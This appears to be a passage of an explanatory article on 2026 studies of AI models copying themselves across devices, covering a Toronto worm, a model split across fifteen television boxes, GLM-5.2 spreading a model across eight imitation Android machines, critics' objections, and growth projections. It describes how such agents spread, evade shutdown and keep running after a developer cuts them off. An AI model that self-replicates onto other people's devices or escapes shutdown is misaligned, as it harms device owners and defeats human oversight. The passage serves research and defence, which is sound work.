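Guan and colleagues write that such a worm has no single point of failure, because an agent that loses one inference server can switch to another. But if defenders shut down every machine running the model, the remaining agents could not generate their next command, so the paper's claim that disabling any subset of the machines would not neutralise the worm goes too far. A network's owner would do well to check the machines with powerful processors first.

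An AI company could not help defenders, because the worm had no customer account to close. Attacking another machine also cost the operator nothing extra, because the victims' machines provided the computing power.

### A model on 15 television boxes

Air and colleagues thought the shortage of suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck for self-replicating models. In their October 2026 study, Zhou and Freeman examined whether a model could spread without data-centre processors, using only the cheap connected devices in people's homes.

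Researchers first tested whether everyday devices could run a useful model. They used 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each and have four gigabytes of memory (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). No single box could hold Gemma 4, a 26-billion-parameter model from Google, so they split the model into small parts and ran one on each box.

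The model ran on the boxes at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 43 minutes. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The test therefore showed that the hardware could run the model, but not that the model could have installed itself there.

The same article relays a calculation for a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) the size of Kimwolf, which had more than two million devices at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. 华尔街见闻 gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, the equivalent of 40 H100 processors, although 133,000 copies at the measured speed would produce only about 52,000. Either way, the botnet would have about as much computing power as a few racks of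 AI servers. It would be slow and weak for its size, but there would be no central place to switch it off.

A smaller model fits on a single cheap device, but it can do less. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a one-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with four gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model followed its rules and handled a vague request sensibly, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was only one evening's experiment, but it illustrates why a model that fits on one device may be too weak to spread. A stronger model needs many devices for every copy.

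### What GLM-5.2 copied

Zhou and Freeman tested spreading separately. They set up a firewalled network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, and started a worm on it to find the other machines and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. The smaller models could not combine the steps.

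华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 spread a different model, one with eight billion parameters. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains that GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. So this was not self-replication in the strict sense, and neither was Claude's installation of Qwen in Palisade's test. If someone had switched off the separate server, the eight small models would have kept running, but GLM-5.2 could not have directed the next attack.

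The installation test also involved two different models. Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters, installed Llama 3.1 8B on eight of nine types of hardware. That comes closer to self-replication, since the two are almost the same size and a model that can install one could probably install the other.

| Test | Who did the installing | Which model ran on the new machines | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
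| Toronto worm | An open-weight model from 2025 | The same model, on machines with a suitable processor | The agent reached 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Television boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B | It ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | It worked on 8 of 9 types |
| Eight imitation Android devices | GLM-5.2, from a separate server | A model with 8 billion parameters | It reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |

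Only the Toronto worm in this table copied the model directing it. In Anthropic's study, no single model was both capable enough to run the whole process and small enough for the devices it took over.

Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the installation task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes described the setting, such as what had gone wrong on a certain machine.

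Of the open-weight models Zhou and Freeman tested, only GLM-5.2 completed every step of replication in their simplified tests. They write that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" could replicate from end to end, so the stronger models must be either closed models or models they expect would succeed too.

### What the critics said and what the researchers concede

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected the study's headline the day after it appeared. Nolan quotes him complaining that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate what Anthropic claimed. Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the researchers had left the target machines without passwords. In his view, the experiment didn't show self-replication, hacking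 or agency.

Zhou and Freeman had already conceded much of this. They say their result is an upper bound on how often a model would succeed in the real world, because the targets were open. They also say that the directing model ran elsewhere. Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

Kurtzer is right that the eight-machine test involved no hacking. The test therefore didn't show whether the model could get past a password, which is a large gap in a study about spreading across other people's devices. Other studies partly fill this gap, because the Toronto worm and Palisade's agents did have to break in. Their targets were poorly protected, but so are many household devices.

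He is also right about self-replication, because the model that spread was not the one in charge. This reason gets less attention than the missing passwords.

The objection that the model was told to spread is weaker, because Zhou and Freeman were testing whether it could spread, not whether it would do so unprompted. As Pan and colleagues said of their own tests, a malicious user could give the same instruction.

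Someone has to start the first copy of any worm, so the result is no weaker if the researchers' launching software did only that. If the software had also started every later copy, the worm would not have been spreading by itself. 华尔街见闻 describes the AI as handling everything from finding a target to launching the next generation, which fits Kurtzer's account only if the software launched just the first copy.

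Other readers were similarly divided. The Dispute Index records that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised objections like Kurtzer's, while Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds. Most of the disagreement is about the warning Anthropic attached to the results, and few of the critics' points contradict the results themselves.

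### The end-of-2026 projection

Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small open-weight models had improved and projected that, at the same rate, small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate.

Even if the forecast is right, it covers only when a small model could do what GLM-5.2 did against machines without passwords, which is less than the headlines suggested. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators carrying their own weights "may be possible soon after", and give no date for one that could spread through real homes. A small model that reached GLM-5.2's level would still have to break into devices, find enough of them close together to run each copy, and work at the speed those devices allow.

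Slow text generation alone could greatly delay its spread. An agent that had to write 100,000 tokens to install one copy would need about three days at the speed of the television boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double within days. If it doubled every three days, one copy could become about a thousand in a month and a million in two, as long as vulnerable devices remained and nobody removed the copies. WannaCry spread far faster, so defenders would have more time to respond, if they noticed.

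In another respect, small models had already surpassed the projection. In Palisade's study, Qwen3.6-27B, which has under 30 billion parameters, broke into three computers in a row in May and installed itself on each. The studies are consistent because Palisade gave the model the address of each target, and every target had a data-centre processor. Small models have not yet been shown to do the same on cheap, unfamiliar devices.

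The strongest evidence for or against the projection would come from running the eight-machine test with a newer model of 30 billion parameters or fewer. News about larger models is weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, from the group behind the October study, lists a post on GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities. A more capable successor to GLM-5.2 extends what large open-weight models can do, but the projection depends on how fast the small ones catch up.

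### Why this says little about closed frontier models

None of these studies tested whether a model could get its weights out of a guarded data centre. A closed model would have to do that before it was in the same position as Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

A closed model would also need much better hardware. Nolan writes that some frontier models may have more than five trillion parameters, about 190 times as many as Gemma 4 26B. At the same ratio of boxes to parameters, one copy would take nearly 2,900 television boxes and would probably be too slow to use. Even if someone leaked the weights, few people would have the machines to run them.

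A closed model could still spread an open-weight one, as Claude did in Palisade's test. If the copies it installed were capable enough, they could keep spreading after the closed model's developer had cut it off.
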